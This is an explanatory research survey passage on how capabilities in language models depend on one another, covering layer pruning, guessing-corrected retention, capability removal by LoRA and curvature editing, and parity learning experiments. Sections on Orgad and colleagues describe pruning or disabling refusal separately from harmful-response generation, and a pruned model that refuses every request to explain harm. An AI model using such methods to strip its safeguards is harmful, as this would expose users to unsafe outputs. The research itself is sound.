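Most of these studies concern models of 7 billion parameters or more. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, studied four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They tested six capabilities that matter when such a model controls other software:

- **Structured output** is writing JSON, a standard data format, that fits a given template.
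- **Function calling** is naming the right software function and giving it the right inputs.
- **Instruction following** is obeying instructions that a program can check.
- **Mathematics** is getting the exact final answer on GSM8K.
- **Safety** is refusing 100 unsafe requests and answering 100 harmless ones.
- **Knowledge** is MMLU.

They removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which they calculated without the first token because it acts as an attention sink. The table shows retention before any retraining. Where guessing matters, it also gives the figure corrected for guessing in brackets.

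| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Mathematics | Structured output | Instruction following | Safety | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 (0.37) | 0.57 (0.24) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.87 (0.68) |
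| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.85 (0.64) | 0.72 (0.09) |

The table can't show which model is most robust, because Dhoka and colleagues chose how many layers to remove separately for each model. They wanted damage they could still measure, and removing four layers from Llama had left five of its six capabilities at their floor. When they tried lighter cuts, Qwen had already lost function calling and mathematics with four layers removed. Llama with one layer removed kept at least 0.75 of every capability except mathematics, which fell to 0.35.

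Function calling and mathematics collapsed in all four models, but the zero for function calling is partly due to the format the test requires. After losing two layers, Llama produced a readable function call for only 6% of the prompts. A model that chose the right function but left out a bracket would score zero, so the test can't distinguish a model that can no longer choose the right function from one that can't write the call correctly. Writing valid JSON may be load-bearing for function calling as this test scores it. Format is a weaker explanation for the loss of mathematics, because the mathematics score depends only on the final number.

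Dhoka and colleagues chose layers in only one way and did not remove an equal number of other layers as a control, so the losses may be specific to the chosen layers or may follow from removing almost any layers.

### Subtracting what guessing would score

Knowledge and safety look robust in the table until the correction for guessing. If $s_0$ is the intact model's score, $s$ the pruned model's score and $\kappa$ the score that guessing would give, then

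$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - \kappa}{s_0 - \kappa}$$

Corrected retention is how far the pruned model scores above guessing, divided by how far the intact model scored above guessing. A value of 1 means no measurable loss, and 0 means the pruned model does no better than guessing.

The knowledge test had 300 questions with four options each, so guessing gets 75 right on average. Dhoka and colleagues report Llama's scores only as rounded fractions, but just one pair of whole numbers fits all of them: 97 right answers before pruning and 74 after. Ordinary retention is 74/97, or 0.76. Corrected retention is

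$$\frac{74 - 75}{97 - 75} = \frac{-1}{22} \approx -0.05$$

The intact model got only 22 more answers right than guessing would, and the pruned model did no better than guessing. Picking options at random would give an ordinary retention of about 0.77.

Dividing by 22 also makes the corrected figure very noisy. A guesser's total on 300 questions typically varies by chance by seven or eight in either direction, which is about a third of 22, so the corrected figure could easily have been 0.3 or −0.4. Dhoka and colleagues call the knowledge results for Llama and OLMo fragile for this reason.

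On the safety test, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The score is the average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, and a response counts as a refusal if it has one of a set list of phrases near its start. A model that writes gibberish never uses those phrases, so it fails on every unsafe request, passes on every harmless one, and scores 0.5.

The correction also changes what the four models seem to have in common. Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six capabilities in each model from most to least damaged and measured the agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For $m$ models and $n$ capabilities,

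$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each capability's rank total over the models and the average rank total. $W$ is 1 if all the models rank the capabilities in the same order and 0 if the rank totals are all equal. With four models and six capabilities, the denominator of $W$ is 3,360. The ordinary retentions give $S = 255.5$ and, after a small adjustment for a tie, $W = 0.92$. The corrected retentions give $S = 173.5$ and $W = 0.62$.

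Agreement falls because the floors had made knowledge and safety look like the two least damaged capabilities in every model. With the floors removed, knowledge is the most damaged capability in Llama, the third most damaged in OLMo and the least damaged in SmolLM2. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from the tests. Function calling and mathematics still collapse after the correction, because guessing scores almost nothing on either.

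### What a little retraining brought back

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on a mixture of general instructions and examples of every capability except knowledge. The intact model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those that passed a check. The table shows retention immediately after pruning and after 1 million and 4.48 million tokens of retraining.

| Model | Function calling | Mathematics | Instruction following |
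|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 / 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 / 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.70 / 0.77 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 / 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.21 / 0.37 | 0.66 / 0.71 / 0.73 |

Function calling and mathematics looked equally lost straight after pruning. A million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Gromov and colleagues used for healing, was enough to restore most of the function calling in three of the four models, but mathematics was still the weakest capability in every model after 4.48 million.

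These figures probably overstate how much the retraining restored. The mathematics examples came from GSM8K's training problems, and the other material also closely resembled the tests. Llama's structured output reached 1.49 times its original score because the intact model had handled the format badly and the retraining taught it. Without a never-trained baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the function calling the models recovered and how much they learned anew.

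The figure of 4.48 million tokens comes from a test of whether planning the training mixture helps. Dhoka and colleagues used 3.48 million tokens on 21 short trial runs to decide how to divide the next million among the kinds of example. Training on an equal mixture for all 4.48 million worked at least as well in every model. The trials led them to predict that mathematics would level off at a retention of about 0.10 in Qwen and 0.04 in SmolLM2, but longer training raised it to 0.29 and 0.34. A short retraining test can therefore make a capability that recovers slowly look permanently lost.

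Retention also depended on which weights were retrained. Training only the last three layers, instead of a LoRA correction to every layer, lowered average retention by 0.05 to 0.18 in three of the four models. Dhoka and colleagues adapted the last-layer method from *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), which compared retraining methods on eight multiple-choice tests.

### A task that needs few layers

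Much of a language model is dispensable for some purposes. One is producing text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and search engines use them to find relevant documents. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) cut the last layers off four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, then trained what was left for only 1,000 steps to produce embeddings.

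On 15 embedding tasks, LLaMA-3-8B scored about 65 with all its layers, 63.1 with half of them and 59.7 with a fifth. Removing 30% of Mistral-7B's layers lowered its score by less than 0.1 points. Even the final layer was unnecessary, although Gromov and colleagues had found that models need it to generate text. D K and colleagues suggest that the early layers mostly represent the text and the last ones use that representation to predict the next token, which an embedding doesn't require.

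This result concerns what the remaining layers can learn to do, because the training came after the cut. The full-size models needed the same training to produce good embeddings. The scores may also overstate how well the smallest models do, because even crude embeddings place some related passages together. Still, the contrast with arithmetic is large. The deep layers of a Llama model are close to optional if $F$, the set of capabilities that must survive, contains only embeddings, but load-bearing if $F$ includes mathematics.

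### What a sound set of tests needs

Tests should cover every capability the user needs to keep, and at least some should require long answers. Short tests should accompany the long ones to help trace the cause of a failure. For example, adding one-digit sums to a set of word problems shows whether the model can still calculate, and counting the answers that a program can read shows how much of a loss is due to formatting. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text takes little compute and detects general damage, but it can't replace either kind of test.

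The intact model also has to score well above guessing on each test, so that a loss can show up as a lower score, and on enough questions that luck can't account for the difference. Results should include the corrected retention for each capability, because an average can stay high even when one capability is lost completely, as happened with XSum.

Researchers should not use the test questions to choose the layers or retrain the model. At least one test of each capability should look unlike the retraining data, or a model that has only learned the test's format will seem to have recovered. Experiments on layers need a matched control as much as experiments on smaller components do.

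If a model can fail in two opposite ways, the tests should report each one separately. The intact Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones, for a safety score of 0.73. One retrained version refused 50% and 6%, respectively, for a score of 0.72. Its retention was therefore 0.99, even though it now complied with half of the unsafe requests.

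## Mapping which capabilities depend on others

Researchers map dependencies by removing one capability at a time and testing all the others each time. The results form a square table. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds $R_{i \to j}$, the retention of capability $j$ after the removal of capability $i$. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Removed from the model | Calculation | Word problems | Translation |
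|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Word problems | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Translation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

Each row shows how well the model performs each capability after one has been removed. For example, a model without calculation fails at word problems but still translates. Each column shows how well the model performs one capability after each removal, so a low value off the diagonal means that capability may depend on the one removed. If a value on the diagonal is high, the model never lost the capability, so the rest of that row is uninformative.

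In the table, removing calculation leaves word problems with a retention of 0.10, while removing word problems leaves calculation with 0.93. This suggests that word problems depend on calculation, but not the reverse.

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when an intervention impairs one capability and spares another, as when removing the ability to solve word problems leaves calculation intact. In a double dissociation, a different intervention also impairs the second capability and spares the first. Calculation and translation are doubly dissociated in the example, since the model can lose either one and keep the other.

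Full tables are rare because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of capabilities. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, which make 2,116 cells. Most studies report a few rows, or only an average for each row.

### Why an asymmetry is weak evidence

Suppose a model does an easy task and a hard task with the same 100 neurons, and neither task uses the other's output. The easy task requires any 30 of the neurons, and the hard task requires at least 90. Disabling 20 neurons stops the model from doing the hard task but leaves the easy task unharmed. Stopping it from doing the easy task requires disabling more than 70, which also stops it from doing the hard task.

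The table then shows a retention of 1 for the easy task without the hard one, and 0 for the hard task without the easy one. It would look the same if the hard task depended on the easy one. Word problems are harder than bare sums, so the invented table above could have come from a model like this.

Shared components can also produce an asymmetry. Suppose calculation uses ten attention heads, and word problems use the same ten plus forty others. Disabling the ten ruins both capabilities, while disabling the forty ruins only word problems. But if the ten heads merely copy digits from one place to another, word problems depend on digit-copying and may not depend on calculation. The fall in mathematics performance when Kum and colleagues removed coding is one cell of such a table. It could likewise mean that mathematics depends on coding, or only that the two share components.

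A double dissociation rules out difficulty as the whole explanation. In the model with 100 neurons, no amount of damage could impair the easy task and spare the hard one. But it doesn't prove that each capability has its own part of the network. The psychologist David Plaut argued this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Damage to some connections impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to others impaired concrete words more, although the network had no separate parts for the two kinds of word. Concrete words had richer meanings in that network, so they relied more on the connections that refined a rough first estimate of a word's meaning.

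Plaut's objection matters less for deciding whether a capability is load-bearing. If a model can still calculate after losing the ability to translate, then calculation can work without translation, however the two are arranged in the network. The objection applies to the further claim that calculation and translation are in different parts of the network.

Researchers can partly address the problem of difficulty by increasing the damage gradually and comparing the two capabilities at each step, instead of at just one.

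### Selective pruning of coding ability

An early attempt of this kind came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They tried to remove coding from several families of open models of up to about 7 billion parameters, using a method they call selective pruning. It compares how active each neuron is on the text to forget, here computer code, with how active it is on the text to retain, here a general collection with most of the code filtered out. If $z_n(d)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $d$, then

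$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n) + \epsilon}, \qquad I_D(n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores by setting them to zero, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating helps find neurons that compensate for the pruned ones.

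In the largest OPT model, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. This method can therefore only partly remove coding ability if the model has to keep 90% of its accuracy on general text.

One wrong token can make a whole program fail, so Kum and colleagues' test was much stricter than next-token accuracy. That is partly why the total loss of programming they achieved looks more impressive.

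Pochinkov and Schoots also ran the procedure in reverse, keeping code and pruning general text, and the targeted ability again declined more. This is a double dissociation of degree, because pruning can damage either ability much more than the other but still damages both.

How well two abilities separate depends on the pair. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as expected of more similar tasks. In image classifiers, recognising birds separated easily from recognising everything else. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether the pruning removed the models' knowledge of programming or only their ability to handle text laid out like code.

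### Removing a capability as a low-rank change

Pruning whole neurons is a crude way to remove a capability if the same neuron serves several. The method in *SCALPEL*, the attempt to remove 24 capabilities from a small Llama model, adds a trained correction to the weights instead. The correction is a LoRA, which people normally use to teach a model something. For a weight matrix $W$,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

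Here $r$ is the rank of the change, set to 2, and $\alpha$ controls its size. $A$ therefore has two rows and $B$ has two columns. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights, but $A$ and $B$ together contain only 8,000 numbers. The correction responds to only two patterns in the matrix's input, which makes it more likely to affect one capability without changing the others.

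Each training example has a prompt $x$, a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$. Training reduces the gap

$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

until the model no longer prefers the right answer. For a prompt asking for the German word for "sun", the intact model gave "Sonne" a probability 0.92 higher than "Mond" (moon). After the removal of translation, the difference was zero. A further penalty keeps the correction's effect on ordinary text small, and two others keep the correction itself small and concentrated in few places.

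The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The last column is the average accuracy on about 50 questions from each of the 24 tasks.

| Capability removed | Its own accuracy, before and after (%) | Perplexity | Average over 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.1 | 0.497 |
| Translation | 82.5 / 57.5 | 11.1 | 0.513 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 / 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.516 |
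| Logical reasoning | 93.9 / 51.5 | 11.3 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9 / 56.4 | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Language understanding | 100.0 / 96.7 | 13.6 | 0.477 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 / 24.1 | 17.2 | 0.426 |
| Language generation | 100.0 / 77.8 | 50.6 | 0.415 |

Removing translation did not change perplexity, while removing language generation raised it from 11 to 51. The paper's explanation, that generation relies on broad and shared circuitry, is plausible, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the result comes close to testing the same ability twice. The model still answered 77.8% of the generation questions correctly. The procedure harmed prediction in general more than the ability it was meant to remove, so this result can't show what depends on generation.

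Several other diagonal values have problems. Language understanding fell by only three points and spatial reasoning rose slightly, so the model didn't lose either. Mathematics fell to zero, which is lower than losing the capability should produce. The paper defines accuracy as how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model with no mathematical ability should score about 50%. A score of zero means the model always gave the wrong answer a higher probability, which requires being able to tell the two apart. The gap in the formula can fall below zero, so training may have reversed the preference instead of erasing it. This assumes the table uses the paper's stated definition, but the scoring may have been stricter, because the intact model's 12% on one task is hard to explain under that definition.

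The last column is the most useful for mapping dependencies, and removing common sense lowered it the most. A fall of 0.118 averaged over 24 tasks could mean that the model completely failed nearly three tasks it had previously done perfectly, or that it got slightly worse at every task. The average can't distinguish these, so the experiment doesn't show which capabilities depend on common sense. Differences of one or two hundredths, such as the apparent gain after removing translation, are probably due to chance, since the average is based on about 1,200 questions.

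The paper also compared the low-rank method with eight others on five capabilities, including the name task of completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. DiffMean locates components by comparing average activations on right and wrong answers. Adding noise to those components lowered accuracy on names by 18 points, but it also raised perplexity to 210 and lowered the average over the other tasks from 0.50 to 0.05. The low-rank method lowered accuracy on names by 43 points, with perplexity at 11.2 and the average at 0.49.

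The DiffMean results suggest that completing names is load-bearing for nearly everything the model does, while the low-rank results suggest it is optional. The low-rank result is the better guide, because removing the capability once without harming the other abilities is enough to show that they can do without it. If a removal does harm them, the method may just have been imprecise. Low values in a dependency table are therefore provisional until several methods have produced them.

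### What disappears with the flattest directions

A different approach starts from the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed one kind of structure from a model's weights and checked which capabilities got worse. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

They sorted directions in the weights by curvature. A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once, and its curvature is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move that way. In a flat direction, the weights can move with little effect on the average loss.

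Merullo and colleagues wanted to find the weights that let a model recite passages from its training data word for word. Earlier research had linked memorised examples with high curvature, but they point out that averaging over many texts reverses this link. Suppose the model uses one direction in its weights only for a single memorised passage, and that direction has a curvature of 50 on that passage and 0 on 999 other texts. Its average curvature is 0.05. A direction that all 1,000 texts use, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average of 1, which is 20 times higher.

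Computing every second derivative of a large model is impossible in practice, so they used an approximation known as K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). The procedure has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each chosen MLP matrix $W$, record the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ of the loss with respect to its output.
2. Average these into two smaller matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Together they approximate the curvature for the whole of $W$.
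3. Find the eigenvectors of each. An eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly that pattern occurs. An eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to it.
4. Rewrite $W$ as a sum of components, each of which reads one input pattern and writes one output pattern:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

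5. Give each component the curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the $\lambda$ values are 4 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. The largest alone exceeds 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three.

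Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. They chose the layers and the 60% threshold by trying various settings on memorised passages. The table shows the range of retention they report for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.95–1.06 |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 0.93–0.99 |
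| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 0.74–0.86 |
| Mathematics | 0.66–0.74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 0.03–0.16 |

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of training passages exactly for 48 tokens, and after it only 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also made the model moderately worse at predicting text in general.

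The clearest comparison uses TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when it had to answer from memory, but only from 0.76 to 0.72 when it also received the relevant Wikipedia page. It could still read the questions and find the answers on a page, so most of the loss is in retrieving facts from its weights.

The model's accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country and its largest city, barely changed, while its accuracy on companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78%. "Factual knowledge" is therefore too broad for a single row or column in a dependency table.

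The ranges in the table also leave out some variation. In a wider set of 27 tasks, accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a retention of 0.40, and retention on object counting was 0.63. Both are below the range for mathematics. But accuracy on logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

On some of the other reasoning tasks, the model was already close to chance before the edit, so its scores couldn't have fallen much. For example, it scored 15.2% at tracking seven shuffled objects, where guessing gives 14%. But reasoning did survive well on tasks where the intact model was clearly competent.

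### A dependence inside one task

Mathematical word problems test several abilities at once, and one problem from GSM8K shows that the edit damaged the model's arithmetic but not its ability to set up the problem. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, but then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. The intact model wrote the same steps and got the correct total of 260.

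The edited model interpreted the question correctly, set up every step in the right order and did both multiplications correctly, but got the final sum wrong. The final answer depends on calculation even though the plan doesn't, so a table with one column for word problems would count this answer as a loss of mathematics. Separate columns for planning a solution and for calculating would show planning intact and calculation damaged.

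If a typical solution needs three calculations, getting each one right 87% as often as before would lower the score by a third ($0.87^3 = 0.66$), which matches GSM8K's retention of 0.66. But the sheep problem is one well-chosen example, and Merullo and colleagues say that not all of the edited model's answers follow the original so closely. Checking each written calculation with a calculator would show how many of the lost points come from arithmetic errors rather than faulty plans.

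A comparison in the same study counts against the idea that arithmetic depends on memorised text in general, even though arithmetic and recitation fell together after the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet, an existing unlearning method, learns which weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given set of memorised passages but still predicts other text well. It lowered exact recitation of similar training passages to 6.0%, with a perplexity of 23.6, so it was about as effective on those passages as the curvature edit and about as damaging overall. But GSM8K retention was 0.90, compared with 0.66 after the curvature edit, so the model can lose most of its recitation of training passages and keep most of its arithmetic. The comparison is imperfect because BalancedSubnet left 60% of the historical quotations intact.

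It seems more likely that arithmetic and recitation both use flat directions without either depending on the other. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different tasks activate these directions and found that simple sums resemble memorised text more than ordinary text does. They suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their results don't show which explanation is correct.

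The contrast between arithmetic and logic is also only a single dissociation. No edit in this study damaged logic while leaving arithmetic intact, so arithmetic may simply be more fragile, like the hard task in the 100-neuron model.

### Capabilities that affect one another without sharing weights

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one capability affects another when the two use different weights. They studied four related capabilities: producing a harmful response, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is harmful. For each capability, they looked for weights with high importance for it and low importance for ordinary requests, set those weights to zero, and tested the other three capabilities.

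They measured the overlap between two lists of weights with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 1,000 weights that share 63 have an index of $63/1937$, or 0.033. Every pair of capabilities had an index below that.

Pruning the ability to produce harmful responses largely spared the ability to refuse, and vice versa (a double dissociation). Other pairs of capabilities were less independent. For example, pruning refusal made the explanations worse. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one way of pruning refusal lowered their average quality from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. The model still wrote fluently but gave absurd reasons, such as objecting to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" is an ambiguous phrase.

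The lists can be separate despite such effects for several reasons. One capability may use the output of another, so damaging the second can impair the first even if they depend on different weights. The lists also contain only the top-ranked weights, and a weight just below the cut-off for explaining may be on the list for refusing. The procedure excludes weights that matter for ordinary requests, so the lists omit any general machinery that the capabilities share. However, the same procedure doesn't always produce low overlap, since its lists for different types of harmful content overlapped considerably.

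A score can also fall while the capability remains intact. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for producing harmful responses, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every request to explain why something was harmful, up from half before pruning. Counting refusals as failures would have suggested that the model could no longer explain harm. When the researchers prevented it from refusing, its explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 originally.

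The researchers could not cleanly remove the Llama model's ability to detect harmful requests. As they pruned more weights, its detection accuracy, its general knowledge and the coherence of its answers declined together and then collapsed. They conclude that detection in this model is deeply entangled with its core language circuits, and they left it out of the table. We would expect this pattern if detection were load-bearing, but general damage from the pruning would look the same, and another method might remove detection cleanly.

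Removing detection did succeed in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and most of the related capabilities remained. However, the model's average score on a set of standard language tests fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

Orgad and colleagues also could not separate factual knowledge from the production of harmful responses in any of the three models they tested. Pruning the weights for answering trivia questions reduced harmful responses roughly in proportion. They suggest that the weights for factual recall may belong to shared language circuits. Harmful responses may also depend on factual knowledge, since any detailed response consists largely of facts. The amount of pruning may also have contributed, because the study's control matched the size of the pruning for harmful responses, not the pruning for trivia questions.

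### Training conditions that make capabilities easier to separate

Some differences between models probably come from their training. Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that coding was harder to separate from general text in Pythia than in OPT, Galactica or RoBERTa. Pythia is the only one of the four trained without dropout. They had expected the opposite, because dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which should encourage several parts to learn the same thing and make a capability harder to remove.

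Comparing types of neuron gives a further hint that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The comparison used the largest gap, at any stage of pruning, between a model's loss of accuracy on code and its loss on general text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, whose MLP layers had dropout, pruning MLP neurons produced a gap of 59.6 points, while pruning attention neurons produced a gap of 28.4. In the similar-sized Pythia model, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. The models also differ in their training data and other details, so the comparison can't isolate dropout as the cause.

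There is better evidence for weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Merullo and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that a model could learn only by memorising. They varied only the weight decay, from 0.05 to 0.6. With more weight decay, the directions activated by memorised images tended to differ more clearly from those activated by normally learned images, with a large jump at around 0.3, a standard setting.

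They also removed flat directions from a classifier trained with random labels. The classifier then gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the randomly labelled images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Memorisation was therefore optional for this classifier and even did some harm. The weight-decay experiment measured activations, not the damage from removal, so it doesn't directly show that stronger weight decay makes ablations cleaner.

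Later stages of training may separate capabilities that are entangled after pre-training. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo-3-7B to reduce harmful responses, allowing accuracy on trivia questions to fall by up to ten points. They disabled refusal so that it couldn't affect the result. Pruning could reduce harmful responses by 38.5% after the model was fine-tuned on example answers, by 94.1% after it was then trained to prefer good answers over bad ones, and by 95.6% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

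Orgad and colleagues think that safety training concentrates the production of harmful responses in fewer, more separate weights. But each later version had also had more training overall, and they say that only a controlled experiment could settle the cause. The result for Mistral-7B-Instruct supports their view. That model had instruction training but no explicit safety training, and pruning it under the same conditions reduced harmful responses by only 39.7%.

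Capabilities also seem easier to separate in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful responses from general knowledge in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in the 7-billion model, but with significant losses, and the separation was cleanest in the 14- and 32-billion models. Pochinkov and Schoots also had less success with smaller models. If this trend holds generally, dependency tables from models of around 1 billion parameters, including the one in *SCALPEL*, will tend to show more entanglement than larger models have.

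## Capabilities needed during training but not afterwards

A model might need a capability to learn something else and then no longer need it, just as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only until it can stand on its own. The dependency tables for trained models would not show this, because they describe only what capabilities need in order to run.

A model may also depend on a capability after training that it didn't need during training. For example, a model trained on French and English might use its English to answer questions about French history because English was available. Removing its English would then make those answers worse, even though a model trained only on French could have learned the same history.

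To test for dependence in learning, researchers train a second model from scratch without the capability and see what else it fails to learn. Write $D$ for the full training data, $D_i$ for the part that teaches capability $i$, and $s_j^{D \setminus D_i}$ for the score on capability $j$ of a model trained without that part. Then

$$T_{i \to j} = \frac{s_j^{D \setminus D_i}}{s_j}$$

$T_{i \to j}$ is the counterpart of the retention $R_{i \to j}$. If $T_{i \to j}$ is low and $R_{i \to j}$ is high, the model needed $i$ to learn $j$ but doesn't need it to do $j$. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, $T$ is high, so multiplication and division are optional for learning addition and subtraction.

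The test is simple in principle but difficult to carry out. The second model has to lack the capability, but training data is rarely labeled by what it teaches, and a model can learn from small amounts of relevant text. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short French phrases inside English documents. Both models should also get the same amount of training, so the experimenter has to replace any text left out, and the replacement may help or harm $j$. Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, so the comparison needs several runs, which few groups can afford for a large model.

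### A task that networks learn only after simpler ones

The clearest case of dependence in learning comes from the parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues. Their task, compositional multitask sparse parity, uses strings of ones and zeros. The first few digits, called control bits, determine which positions among the remaining digits (the task bits) count. The network must output 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. It isn't given the positions that belong to each control bit, so it has to learn them from labeled examples.

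A small version could have three control bits and the nine task bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The first control bit stands for positions 1, 4 and 8, the second for positions 2, 3 and 9, and the third for positions 5, 6 and 7.

| Control bits | Positions to count | Digits there | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2, 3, 9 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
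| 1 1 1 | all nine | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |

The top three rows are simple tasks and the last is a composite task. A network that can already do the simple tasks has a shortcut to the composite one, which is to count the ones among the three simple answers (0, 1 and 1). There are two, which is even, so the composite answer is 0.

In the main experiment, which used four control bits and 64 task bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the sixteen-position composite task when the training data included the simple tasks, and none of 40 did without them. The successful networks typically needed about 200 million examples, a tenth of the limit. The failures can't be due to a shortage of composite examples, because the networks trained on the composite task alone received at least as many as the others, whose data was only a fifth composite.

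Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing. The missing digit reverses the answer half the time, so the loss doesn't fall as the network gets closer to the solution and can't guide training. There are about 489 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Networks don't try the choices one by one, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much easier the simple tasks are. Once a network has learned all four simple tasks, the composite task only requires the parity of their four answers, so the network no longer has to find all 16 positions at once.

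Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the simple answers in its first hidden layer and combines them in the second. To check this, they compared networks of different depths on the mixed data. Of the 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 learned the composite task, compared with 19 of the 40 that had one hidden layer of the same width. Widening the single layer until the network had as many weights as the deeper one didn't help (16 of 40). The deeper networks also learned much faster.

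This supports the explanation but doesn't show that it is complete. Networks with only one hidden layer can't combine the simple answers in a second one, yet nearly half of them still learned the composite task from mixed data. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a broad mixture must also help in some other way.

The task is so contrived that it is unclear whether real tasks have similarly strong effects. Parity is an extreme case, since partial progress on most real skills already improves a model's predictions. For example, a model that knows half the rules of French spelling predicts French better than one that knows none, so training can improve its spelling directly. The experiment shows that a capability can be practically unlearnable without simpler ones, but not how often this happens in language models.

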